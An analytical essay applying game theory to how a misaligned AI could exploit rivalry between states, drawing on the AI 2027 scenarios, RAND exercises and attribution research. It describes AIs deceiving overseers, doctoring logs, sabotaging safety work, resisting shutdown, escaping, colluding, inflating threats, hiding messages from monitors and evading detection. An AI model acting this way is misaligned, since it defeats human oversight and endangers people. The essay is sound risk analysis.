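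Secrecy can help the AI or hurt it. The payment to A is useful only if B finds out that A has accepted, so the AI would want to publicise that deal while hiding any breach of a promise of exclusive service. But B has reason to doubt such an announcement, since the AI would make it whether or not it was true. The outcome then depends on how B interprets a private approach. Segal's analysis of secret offers assumes that a buyer who receives an unexpected offer still believes that the others received the offers it expected. Under that belief, joint refusal remains stable in the stag hunt. But a government that takes every approach from the AI as a sign that its rival has had one too could quickly pass the one-third threshold.

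Approaching governments one at a time also helps the AI. In a second example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist earns 10 from each of 100 customers if 90 of them sign, and each customer loses 14 if it succeeds. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But it can publicly pay the first 70 customers a total of 980. It would then gain from buying the 20 signatures it still needed, so the remaining customers know that refusing is pointless and sign for nothing. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) tested this with people playing seller and buyers, and sellers who made their offers in sequence excluded competitors significantly more often than sellers who made them all at once. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) found a similar effect in a model of lawsuits. A defendant facing several plaintiffs can settle for less than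 their claims are worth in total, and the plaintiffs do worse if there are more of them or if the offers come one after another.

*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment in which communication between buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, and sellers responded with more generous offers. When sellers could offer different terms, communication led them to make divide-and-conquer offers, and exclusion was more likely than under equal terms. Governments that consult each other might therefore reject an open letter that promises them all the same thing, but one of them might still accept a private offer. The players were risking money, not their survival, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often real governments would give in.

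Deadlines would help the AI because time makes it easier for states to keep refusing. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) examines such tactics in the stag hunt and in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the original two-state offer comes up every year, and states value each year's payoff at 90 percent of the same payoff a year earlier. If A accepts this year, it gains 3, but B responds by accepting from next year on, and A then gets −4 a year. Those later payoffs are worth −36 today, so A is better off refusing for as long as B does. With these numbers, A would profit from accepting only if it could hide the deal for about nine years.

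An AI could prevent this by offering help only to governments that accept within a week. B would then have no chance to respond to A's choice, and the game would again have only one round. Very fast progress could have the same effect without a deadline. If one year of the AI's help gave A a lead that B could never make up, B's threat to accept later would not deter A.

### Agent-4's offer to several dozen governments

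Agent-4 approaches foreign governments late in a longer story that AI Futures Project published in early 2026. Unlike the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario, the story has three American companies within a month of each other in AI development and a misaligned system that resists being shut down. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion matters more. The story is set in 2027, which the group considers a plausible date but not the most likely one, and it thinks the same dynamics could play out in 2030 or 2035.

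In September, researchers at the leading company, OpenBrain, gather evidence that their model Agent-4 is deceptive and seeks power. Agent-4 expects them to restrict it or shut it down. It does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, and it uses that position to let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed. The theft gives it compute, an ally and an excuse if anyone notices. The ally is Deep-1, which is also misaligned and already runs most of the research at the Chinese company DeepCent, and the two agree to work together.

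In October someone leaks the researchers' concerns to the press. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competing American model that is in fact mostly aligned, to test each other. Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and draws attention to Elara-3's oddest behaviour, so the results are ambiguous. The White House decides it cannot run a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and shuts Agent-4 down. Chinese experts, whom Deep-1 subtly steers, suspect Washington's real complaint is that Agent-4 would not serve American dominance. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, though it keeps the weights. Before the freeze, Agent-4 sends copies of itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

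On November 5, Agent-4 leaks its weights onto every platform it can reach and sends a letter to foreign leaders. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely but says they should trust the United States even less, because Washington has more compute than the rest of the world combined and within a year will have a superintelligence that makes global domination trivial. Agent-4 promises that governments that host it can watch everything it does and unplug it whenever they like, and warns that those that decline will fall behind those that accept. It also hints to some leaders that it could help them personally.

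Most of this letter is about the consequences of refusing. It presents each leader with the −6 in the two-state game twice, once from the United States and once from other host states. It also describes Agent-4's conflict as a quarrel with Washington alone. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) argues that divide-and-conquer tactics often work because bystanders cannot tell whether an attack comes from a local grievance or belongs to a wider campaign. Bystanders who decide it is a local grievance stay out, and the isolated victim gives in. Dividing them is easier when they think their own fate depends little on the victim's, as governments that resent American power might.

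Agent-4 also gives up the chance to auction exclusive access to itself, because anyone can download its weights. It can still refuse to cooperate or deliberately perform badly for a user it dislikes. Being hosted instead gives it compute, a way into infrastructure and the attention of powerful people.

### The American counter-offer and the settlement

The United States responds by threatening any government that hosts Agent-4 with public condemnation, the expulsion of its diplomats and broad trade restrictions. It also makes a rival offer to governments that agree not to host Agent-4. They can share a Sovereign Compute Fund containing 15 percent of America's AI compute, on which they can run and adapt the most powerful version of Elara-3. In return, they let American auditors regularly inspect their large data centres for signs of Agent-4, and the United States opens its own data centres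 to foreign inspectors. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, also get votes on certain high-stakes decisions about American AI.

In the two-state game, the penalties for hosting and the rewards for refusing must together be worth more than 3 to make refusal the best choice whatever a rival does. If the package were worth 2.5, the two states would not both accept, but one would still gain 0.5 by accepting alone. For a government that fears American power, the American package is also worth less than it appears, because it leaves 85 percent of the compute in American hands and Washington doesn't guarantee access to later and better models.

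All of the closest allies and some other countries accept. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4 cautiously for low-stakes work. Agent-4 then makes itself harder to do without. It helps hacker groups and criminal syndicates, while governments that use it for law enforcement see crime fall sharply. As tension with the United States rises, many hosts let it control targeting for drones and missiles. If they don't, it plants backdoors in their military software.

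On December 4, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. On Elara-3's advice, the United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure. This denies Agent-4 and the upgraded Chinese model, now called Deep-2, a wider war that might have let them take over.

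Deep-2 and Agent-4 turn to bargaining instead, telling Elara-3 that they will use their conventional and biological weapons if there is no deal. They would probably lose, but Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and dislikes taking risks, so they can ask for more than their strength alone would get them. The models agree to leave Earth under Elara-3's care and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

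Governments sign a public arms control treaty that hides this division from everyone except a few senior American officials. The treaty shuts down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI compute for the first few months. Over the following year, factories produce chips that can run only Consensus-1, a new AI that the three models design to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. The host governments get almost nothing from their bargain. China's leaders learn that Deep-2 and Agent-4 have betrayed them only when an American-led coalition overthrows them decades later.

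### Which steps carry the story

The theft is fairly plausible if a model already does much of a developer's security work, since Agent-4 only has to overlook an intrusion that somebody else is attempting. The American shutdown is more doubtful. One reader commenting on the scenario on AI Futures Project's site argued that Washington would never destroy such a powerful weapon and would move it into a secret programme instead. Another thought neither the public nor the government would care until it was too late, and the scenario's lead author replied that he puts a lot of probability on an inadequate response. If the government failed to act, Agent-4 would not need foreign hosts, because it could pursue its goals from inside OpenBrain.

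The scenario also assumes that more than a dozen governments can run Agent-4 well enough to benefit. It mentions "sufficient compute" as a condition but doesn't identify which countries meet it. Large AI data centres are scarce outside the United States and China, so Pakistan or Brazil might be able to run only a few copies. That might be enough for cyber defence and advice to ministers, but probably not for research that could bring them level with the United States.

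The idea that an AI can exploit rivalry depends most on countries refusing the American offer, which is plausible for some countries and not for others. Russia and Iran already live under American sanctions and would expect little from an American fund. India and Brazil trade heavily with the United States and its allies, and could lose a great deal for a model they use only for low-stakes tasks. India might still refuse the inspections if it believed that Pakistan would host Agent-4, and Pakistan might reason the same way about India. This is the two-state game, and it would give both governments a better reason to host Agent-4 than resentment of Washington does. But the scenario includes both countries on its list without describing any such rivalry between them.

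In the scenario, governments go from cautious trials to giving Agent-4 control of weapons within about three weeks. That pace is hard to believe, because ministries rarely buy, test and connect a targeting system that fast. War can speed them up, and Agent-4 hacks some of the governments that hesitate. But if the same steps took two years, the United States would have time to build a far better model, and Agent-4's leverage would shrink. How much time Agent-4 has depends on how fast the Americans advance. The lead author estimated in a longer draft that sabotage would slow AI progress by about 10 percent. A reader who expected a war over chips thought that attacks on power supplies, staff and factories could slow it much more, which would strengthen Agent-4's position.

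The settlement is the least secure part of the scenario, as its creators acknowledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. The lead author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have broken down, and says he chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. He also tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and fell back on Consensus-1, an idea from AI 2027. The inspections depend on auditors being able to recognise Agent-4 even when it tries to disguise itself, which is also uncertain.

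One reader asked how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove that they had dangerous weapons without giving up the secrecy that protected them. The lead author answered that the two planned to attack immediately if the talks failed, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it learned. The reader also asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which the United States mysteriously gave up its lead. The author replied that they would otherwise face war or powerlessness, and that several AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion would all urge them to sign. The first reason follows the logic of the two-state game, in which a state accepts a bad deal because the alternative is worse. The second assumes that the AIs are so persuasive that they could bring about almost any ending the author wanted.

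Agent-4 would have gained leverage even if the talks had failed to produce a treaty or a division of the universe. By December, governments with armies host it, and the United States cannot remove it without confronting them. It has this leverage because those governments refused the American offer and increasingly rely on Agent-4.

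## Advising both rivals, and deals between their AI systems

A misaligned AI that never leaves its developer does not need a host state, because it already has a data centre. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, argued that such a system would usually do better to stay. A few leading companies control most of the chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the systems inside those companies. Every attempt to spread would also raise the chance of detection, and people would then unite against it. If it stays and seems trustworthy, its developer will start to rely on it for strategic decisions. Officials who see colleagues getting more done with its help will feel pressure to use it too, and in time it could steer the people who run the country.

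Lifland allows exceptions. An AI has little to lose by escaping if it expects its developer's next model to have different goals, or if well-behaved models at other companies could expose it.

After its escape, Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear the United States. An AI that does not escape can exploit its own government's fear of a rival by giving that government reasons to trust it with more responsibility.

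### How an adviser could inflate a threat

A government with a very capable AI will ask it what the rival is building. The answer depends on satellite images, intercepted messages and technical judgements that few people can assess, and the government's own analysts will probably be using the same AI. If the AI overstates the threat, it can propose weapons that only it can design, and ask to control them, arguing that human operators would react too slowly. The rival sees the new weapons factories and builds more weapons of its own, which makes the AI's warning look correct.

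Suppose two states have 100 drones each, and each tries to match the fleet it believes the other has. Every year, both states' AI advisers overstate the rival's fleet by 20 percent. In the first year, each state is told its rival has 120 drones, so it builds up to that number. The next year the advisers report 144, and after five years each state has about 249 drones. Officials who compare last year's warning with the rival's current fleet will find that the warning was correct.

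One dishonest adviser is enough to start the spiral, though the fleets grow about half as fast. After four years both states have 144 drones, compared with 207 if both advisers exaggerate. The result depends on how the states respond. If each wants only 80 percent as many drones as it thinks the other has, an exaggeration of 20 percent makes it aim for 96 percent of the rival's true number, and both fleets slowly shrink. The advisers would then have to exaggerate by more than 25 percent to make the fleets grow.

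A rival's progress toward human-level AI is harder to measure than its stock of drones. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race for human-level AI or in the ambiguous period before anyone has it. That ambiguity would help a dishonest adviser, because officials who cannot tell how close the rival is to a breakthrough have little basis for rejecting an alarming estimate.

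A state with an honest AI adviser might also build up its arms. In the more hopeful of the two endings to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), OpenBrain slows down and builds a trustworthy system called Safer-3. Safer-3 tells the president that he could hold back and let China overtake the US, race to crush China, or make a deal, and he decides to race. A misaligned Chinese system makes similar arguments to China's leaders, and both countries start building robots as fast as they can. An observer could not tell from the advice or the build-up which adviser was honest.

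### The race ending of AI 2027

The other ending is the fullest published account of a misaligned adviser. In autumn 2027, an older model called Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise is added to Agent-4, which suggests that it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. OpenBrain's researchers then warn that Agent-4 may be working against the company. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

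In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have also frightened him about misalignment. The US president turns him down because the United States is winning.

By the end of the year, Agent-5 is advising cabinet-level officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. It uses ordinary methods, such as good advice, favours and well-timed evidence. AI Futures Project says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

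The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two systems have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist these threats within a few months, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs use the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and ordinary regulations don't apply, and by the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month.

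In 2029, with both sides heavily armed, the two systems propose a peace. Each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a successor that the systems design together, supposedly to help both countries flourish. Under international monitoring, the United States swaps out every chip that runs Agent-5. But Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two misaligned systems' goals. It waits until robots can run the economy without people, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

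The two systems have good reason to encourage an arms race, though they never intend to fight a war. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity, which the systems need to survive without humans, and a war would destroy some of it.

The warnings about Chinese weapons come late in the story, though. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return was around the end of 2027, and Agent-5 alarms the generals in 2028. Its warnings speed up the factories, but people have already lost control by then. They lost it through the 6–4 vote and the rejected treaty, and both decisions depended on a real Chinese competitor. The race ending therefore better supports the claim that a misaligned AI would benefit from an existing rivalry than the claim that it could create one.

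### What the scenario's creators have changed

Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely than OpenBrain's dominance. One company seemed to be ahead when the team started writing in early 2024, and he says they could have foreseen the change if they had guessed that compute would not stay concentrated. A close race would let a government compare advice from different companies' models, though Lifland suspects the government might pick a favourite company and use its AI for everything. A close race would also make the companies less willing to slow down.

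He is also unsure about the ending. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent, since it would give up little by keeping people alive. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. He recalls thinking even then that the particular goals they gave the AIs were perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely.

The dates have moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and a July update raised this to about 75 percent. Then Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had expected it to five months later. All of them now forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably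 bring an AI researcher that a company would choose over the best human team.

AI Futures Project has since published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is close to the treaty that the president rejects in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

### When two misaligned systems would cooperate

Asked whether several misaligned AIs could cooperate, Lifland answered "probably, but unclear", because it depends on how similar their goals are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that they would, because it is rational for two AIs to work together at humans' expense if each can achieve more that way. But people often fail to make deals that would benefit both sides. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists understanding, communication, commitments and institutions among the things cooperation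 requires, and two AIs in hostile countries would start with few of these.

The two AI systems would at least share an interest in not being replaced. If either government discovered what its system was doing, it would probably try to shut the system down and warn the other government. Fighting each other would also be dangerous. Gatlen, who wrote a long response to AI 2027, illustrates this with a fight that has a 50 percent chance of destroying both systems, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving the Chinese system in control. If they instead held a lottery to decide which of them to delete, with Agent-5 surviving 80 percent of the time, each would double its chance of winning. Any lottery that gives Agent-5 between a 40 and 90 percent chance of surviving is better for both than fighting.

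Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have to communicate to agree on the odds, and AI Futures Project doesn't explain how they manage this across two heavily guarded networks. The two systems could perhaps hide messages in the cyberattacks that each country launches against the other, or in arms control talks where both governments rely on AI advice.

The two systems could also achieve a lot without any contact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion can be explicit or tacit, depending on whether the parties communicate. The systems could inflate threats tacitly, because each adviser's exaggeration leads its government to build weapons that make the other adviser's warnings come true. They would need to negotiate only later, to end the arms race on terms that suited them both.

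Either system might break such an agreement by informing on the other. Suppose the Chinese system can prove to both governments that Agent-5 is misaligned. The Americans shut Agent-5 down, and the investigation has a chance *s* of exposing the Chinese system as well. If the Chinese system isn't exposed, it has a 50 percent chance of taking control later. Informing therefore gives it a 0.5 × (1 − *s*) chance of control, while Gatlen's lottery gives it 20 percent, so it should inform if *s* is below 60 percent. The weaker system has more reason to inform because the pact offers it less. Agent-5 could offer better odds, and at 35 percent the Chinese system would inform only if *s* were below 30 percent. Agent-5 could also raise *s* by collecting evidence against its partner and arranging for its release if anything went wrong. If each system could expose the other, both might keep quiet for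 a long time.

An informer also has to convince people, which Elara-3's tests of Agent-4 failed to do. Gatlen thinks the weaker system might not need proof, because it could get China to threaten or bomb American data centres, or persuade the world to shut both systems down. He guesses there is about a 70 percent chance that it would have enough influence of this kind to make a deal worthwhile, if negotiating had no downsides.

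Some deals would require more trust than this. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a model, GPT-6, hiding a flaw in code so that a later model, GPT-8, can use it to escape. GPT-6 cannot influence GPT-8's goals, so it has to be confident that GPT-8 will help it in return. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 need less trust because they exist at the same time and can punish each other for breaking a deal.

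The analysis so far treats each AI as a single party. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that AIs might fight each other over scarce resources, and that parts of a larger system can develop goals that conflict with the system's overall purpose. Agent-5 consists of 400,000 copies that work almost as one mind. If they were less united, a single copy in either country could reveal the pact.

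### A successor that neither side can betray

The two systems address their commitment problem by designing Consensus-1, a new AI that either pursues a compromise between their goals or always obeys an agreed treaty. They then let it take over their computers step by step. AI Futures Project gives the example of a side that cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete. That side has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of the other side's. If each side started with one unit of infrastructure, the cheating side would have 0.7 units against 1.3.

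The protection is weaker when one side is much bigger. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. A side with that lead could cheat at 30 percent replacement and still have 3.5 units of compute against 2.5. It would lose its advantage only at 40 percent. The bigger side could solve this problem by replacing its own chips first, because the smaller side would be too weak to exploit the gap.

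*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggested an early version of the idea, in which several AIs might negotiate a common utility function (a shared measure of what counts as a good outcome) to protect the people they serve. AI Futures Project likewise thinks governments could use a jointly designed AI for honest treaties, if they knew how to give it the goals they wanted. In the race ending, human inspectors help the misaligned systems by checking that the chips really change hands. The inspectors can confirm that Consensus-1 is running everywhere, but they don't know its goals.

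Gatlen doubts that the systems could build it. A model's values may be so bound up with the rest of the network that nobody can extract them and put them into another model. He gives about a 90 percent chance that copying Agent-5's values with more than 99 percent accuracy would take over a year, though he admits that all his figures are intuitions. The weaker system would also have trouble checking the design. If Agent-5 understands AI much better than DeepCent-2 does, it could hide a preference for its own goals. DeepCent-2 might demand better terms for that risk than Agent-5 would accept. Meanwhile, human overseers could grow suspicious, or a third company could build something better.

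The objection about values applies most strongly to a successor that must share all its makers' values. A treaty could be much simpler, giving each system a share of the world's resources and requiring the successor to stop anyone from taking more. This is roughly what happens in the group's later scenario. DeepCent-2 would still have to check that the successor will enforce the treaty fairly, so the difference in ability remains the harder problem.

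### One system in both capitals

The rivals might instead take advice from copies of the same AI, if one government stole the other's model or both used a model whose weights anyone could download. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* singles out collusion between copies as particularly important, because they are likely to share goals by construction. With shared goals, the copies would have no differences to bargain over. They would also need to communicate little, because each could predict the other's actions by considering what it would do itself.

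If both countries use the same AI system, this strategy needs only one failure of alignment. Suppose any given system has a 30 percent chance of being misaligned. A shared system would then be misaligned 30 percent of the time, while two separate systems would both be misaligned 9 percent of the time if their chances were independent. The chance for separate systems would fall between 9 and 30 percent if the same training methods tended to go wrong in the same way, and Lifland says he is quite uncertain how closely such failures are linked.

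However, both governments have to trust what is in effect the same adviser. A government that had stolen a model from its rival would suspect sabotage and probably retrain it, so the plan works only if the model's hidden goals survive the retraining. The copies must also want the same thing, and even identical copies may not. They can work together if they both want to maximise the world's computing power, but they are rivals if each wants power for itself. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem by supposing that individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down and that only the collective tries to preserve itself.

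If each rival uses its own AI system, each system can win trust at home as a national product and avoid the suspicion that a shared model would attract. But both systems would have to be misaligned, find each other, agree on terms and prevent betrayal. A shared system seems more likely where governments use foreign models, and two colluding systems seem more likely where each great power builds its own. Threat inflation alone requires neither arrangement, since a single misaligned adviser in one capital can start the spiral.

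### What could expose the pattern

A spy or defector who counted the rival's drones at the time of the first report would find 100, not the 120 the AI reported. A year later, the count would be 120 instead of the reported 144. Independent human intelligence could catch the exaggeration if it was up to date and reached officials without passing through the AI, which could otherwise discredit the source. It would be less useful against claims about the future, such as a claim that the rival plans a first strike in two years, because nobody can photograph a plan.

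A second AI from another company could help officials check such claims, and the close race that Lifland now expects would make one easier to find. If the two advisers disagreed sharply, officials would know that something was wrong, though not which adviser to believe. Agreement would be less informative, because it could mean that both were honest or that both benefited from the same exaggeration. The check would be useless if the adviser being checked had influenced it. In the race ending, OpenBrain monitors Agent-5 with three older models, but two are obsolete, the third is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

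The rival government knows more about its own plans than any adviser in the other capital. If American officials told their Chinese counterparts what they had heard about a Chinese first strike, the Chinese would know immediately whether it was true. But they would deny it in either case, so a single meeting would not settle the question. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo proposes contact more like that between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side talking constantly. Those allies did not trust each other, and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project, but regular contact gives each side many small claims to check and a sense of when the other is lying. Officials would have to do some of that checking themselves. The rivals also talk directly in the negotiations that produce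 Consensus-1, but both delegations rely on their AIs for advice.

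## Hiding behind the rivals' distrust

A misaligned AI could use the distrust between rival states to hide its role in an attack, without advising anyone, making a deal or asking for shelter. If it attacks a power grid, the victim's obvious suspect is a hostile state with a record of hacking, even if the AI plants no false clues. That state cannot easily clear itself, because it would have to open its secret cyber units to an enemy. While the two governments accuse each other, they are unlikely to search their data centres together, and the AI can keep spreading.

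Distrust between states can keep suspicion away from a third party. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes how the US Department of Defense discovered in 1998 that someone was taking sensitive data from its networks. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, and the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

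An AI agent may be harder to trace than a teenager. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the target can record an agent's requests but cannot tell from them who deployed it. If the agent has escaped, there is no operator to find. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This one was different from anything we had handled before* that an AI agent had powered a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's test agents, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*.

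### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which RAND, an American policy research organisation, explored how officials might react to an attack of this kind. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

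Of the 50 players, seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only two of the 14 players in the first run came from the government groups, but all 11 in the fourth did.

In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, but nobody knew who was responsible.

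The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response and moves to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive because it would be very hard to mobilise against China while working closely with it.

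The second half was set a week later. The players heard that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. In all four runs, players said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. They wished that the United States had already set up a back channel to Beijing for such a threat. They also wanted ways to attack the AI, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to contact anyone.

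A government that chose the forceful response in the first week would therefore have to spend the second week asking for help from a country it had just mobilised against. Fear of further attacks makes that mistake more likely. Players in every run worried about what might come next, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. Some of these would hurt a rogue AI even if everybody blamed China. If officials disconnect a data centre that the AI relies on, the AI loses access to it, whatever their reason for disconnecting it.

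The exercises are only modest evidence about a real crisis. All the players took the American side, so the exercises could not show how China's leaders might respond, for example by offering help or mobilising first. The players also learned from the script after a week that AI agents were responsible. That was the hardest question, and a real government might take months to answer it or never do so. Note-takers recorded the discussions, but RAND did not measure how well any response worked. The belief that the responses exclude each other is a judgement made in a two-hour meeting, and it may not hold in a real crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States blockaded Cuba and negotiated privately with Moscow in the same week.

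### How much evidence would change the response

Suppose officials begin with odds of 9 to 1 that a rival state, rather than a rogue AI, carried out an attack. Investigators then find traces that 80 percent of AI attacks would leave but only 20 percent of state attacks would. The traces are four times as likely if an AI was responsible, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the chance that it was an AI rises from 10 percent to 31 percent.

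The officials can retaliate against the rival or cooperate with it against a possible AI. Retaliating against an innocent rival would do 20 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale, and cooperating with a guilty one would do 10. If the chance that an AI is responsible is 31 percent, retaliating has an expected harm of 0.31 × 20, or about 6.2, and cooperating has one of 0.69 × 10, or about 6.9. The officials should therefore retaliate, even though the new evidence favoured an AI and wrongly retaliating would do twice as much harm as wrongly cooperating. Cooperating becomes the better choice only when the chance of an AI exceeds 10/(10 + 20), or about 33 percent.

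| What the officials have | Chance it was an AI | Expected cost of retaliating | Expected cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion alone | 10% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| The first traces | 31% | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| The first traces and the rival's denial | 31% | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| The first traces and a second clue, three times likelier under an AI | 57% | 11.4 | 4.3 |

The rival's denial is almost no evidence of its innocence. An innocent rival would deny the attack, but so would a guilty one in, say, 98 percent of cases. The denial therefore raises the chance that an AI was behind the attack only from 30.8 to 31.2 percent. A denial could change the decision only if guilty states confessed more than one time in nine.

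A second, independent clue that is three times as likely if an AI is responsible would easily change the choice. The odds that an AI is responsible would become 12 to 9, or 57 percent, and the expected loss from retaliating would be well over twice that from cooperating.

But the officials don't know in advance whether they will find the second clue. Suppose it would turn up 60 percent of the time if an AI were responsible and 20 percent if the rival were. If the officials search first, then cooperate or retaliate depending on whether they find it, their expected loss is about 3.8, compared with 6.2 for retaliating immediately. Searching is worthwhile as long as the delay adds less than about 2.3 to their loss. An AI that wanted to remain hidden would therefore gain by making delay look dangerous, perhaps with a second attack or a rumour of one.

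The precautions that RAND's players favoured could also change the decision without any new evidence. If better defences reduced the harm from trusting a guilty rival from 10 to 8, a 29 percent chance that an AI was responsible would justify cooperation, and the first traces would be enough to reach that threshold.

Investigators would still need clues that distinguish an AI from a state. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists, including cybersecurity engineers and open-source investigators, about detecting AI systems outside human control. The specialists considered the most reliable behavioural clues to be doing far more than a task requires and applying the skill of a state's hackers to a trivial aim. Activity that never pauses for sleep is a weaker clue because it is easy to imitate. An AI that knew how investigators used these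 clues could avoid the second by attacking targets that a hostile state would plausibly choose.

Records of computing use would be harder to disguise. A capable agent running on rented computers has to send its work through a small number of cloud companies, and Bollinger and colleagues report that the specialists had more confidence in monitoring that traffic than in any other method. But companies keep many of the most useful logs to themselves, and an agent running on its own hardware leaves much less for outsiders to see. If the traffic goes through a company in the rival country, the best evidence of the rival's innocence would come from the rival itself, and the victim would have reason to think that the rival had forged it.

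### False flags, and states that blame an AI

A state's prior suspicions matter as much as the clues when it decides whom to blame. In Baliga and colleagues' model, several possible attackers face one defender, who receives an unreliable signal about whether an attack occurred and who carried it out. The defender wants to punish only the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more often and the others less. The others then run less risk of punishment, so they attack more too. Wolitzky, a coauthor, told MIT News that if the United States always blames Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

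The model does not include a rogue AI among its attackers, but such an AI would be an extreme case of an attacker that nobody suspects. If the rival became more aggressive and the starting odds against an AI being responsible rose to 19 to 1, the chance that it was an AI would be only 17 percent after the first traces, instead of 31 percent. The AI would be better hidden without having done anything. The attackers in the model also fear retaliation, whereas bombing one data centre does little to deter an AI with copies in ten countries. The main benefit of identifying the AI is therefore that governments can begin to hunt for it together.

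An attacker can hide better by planting clues that implicate another state. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. American authorities concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had launched it through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a believable culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures, among other targets. This fits Baliga and colleagues' result that attackers using false flags are more likely to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to recognise.

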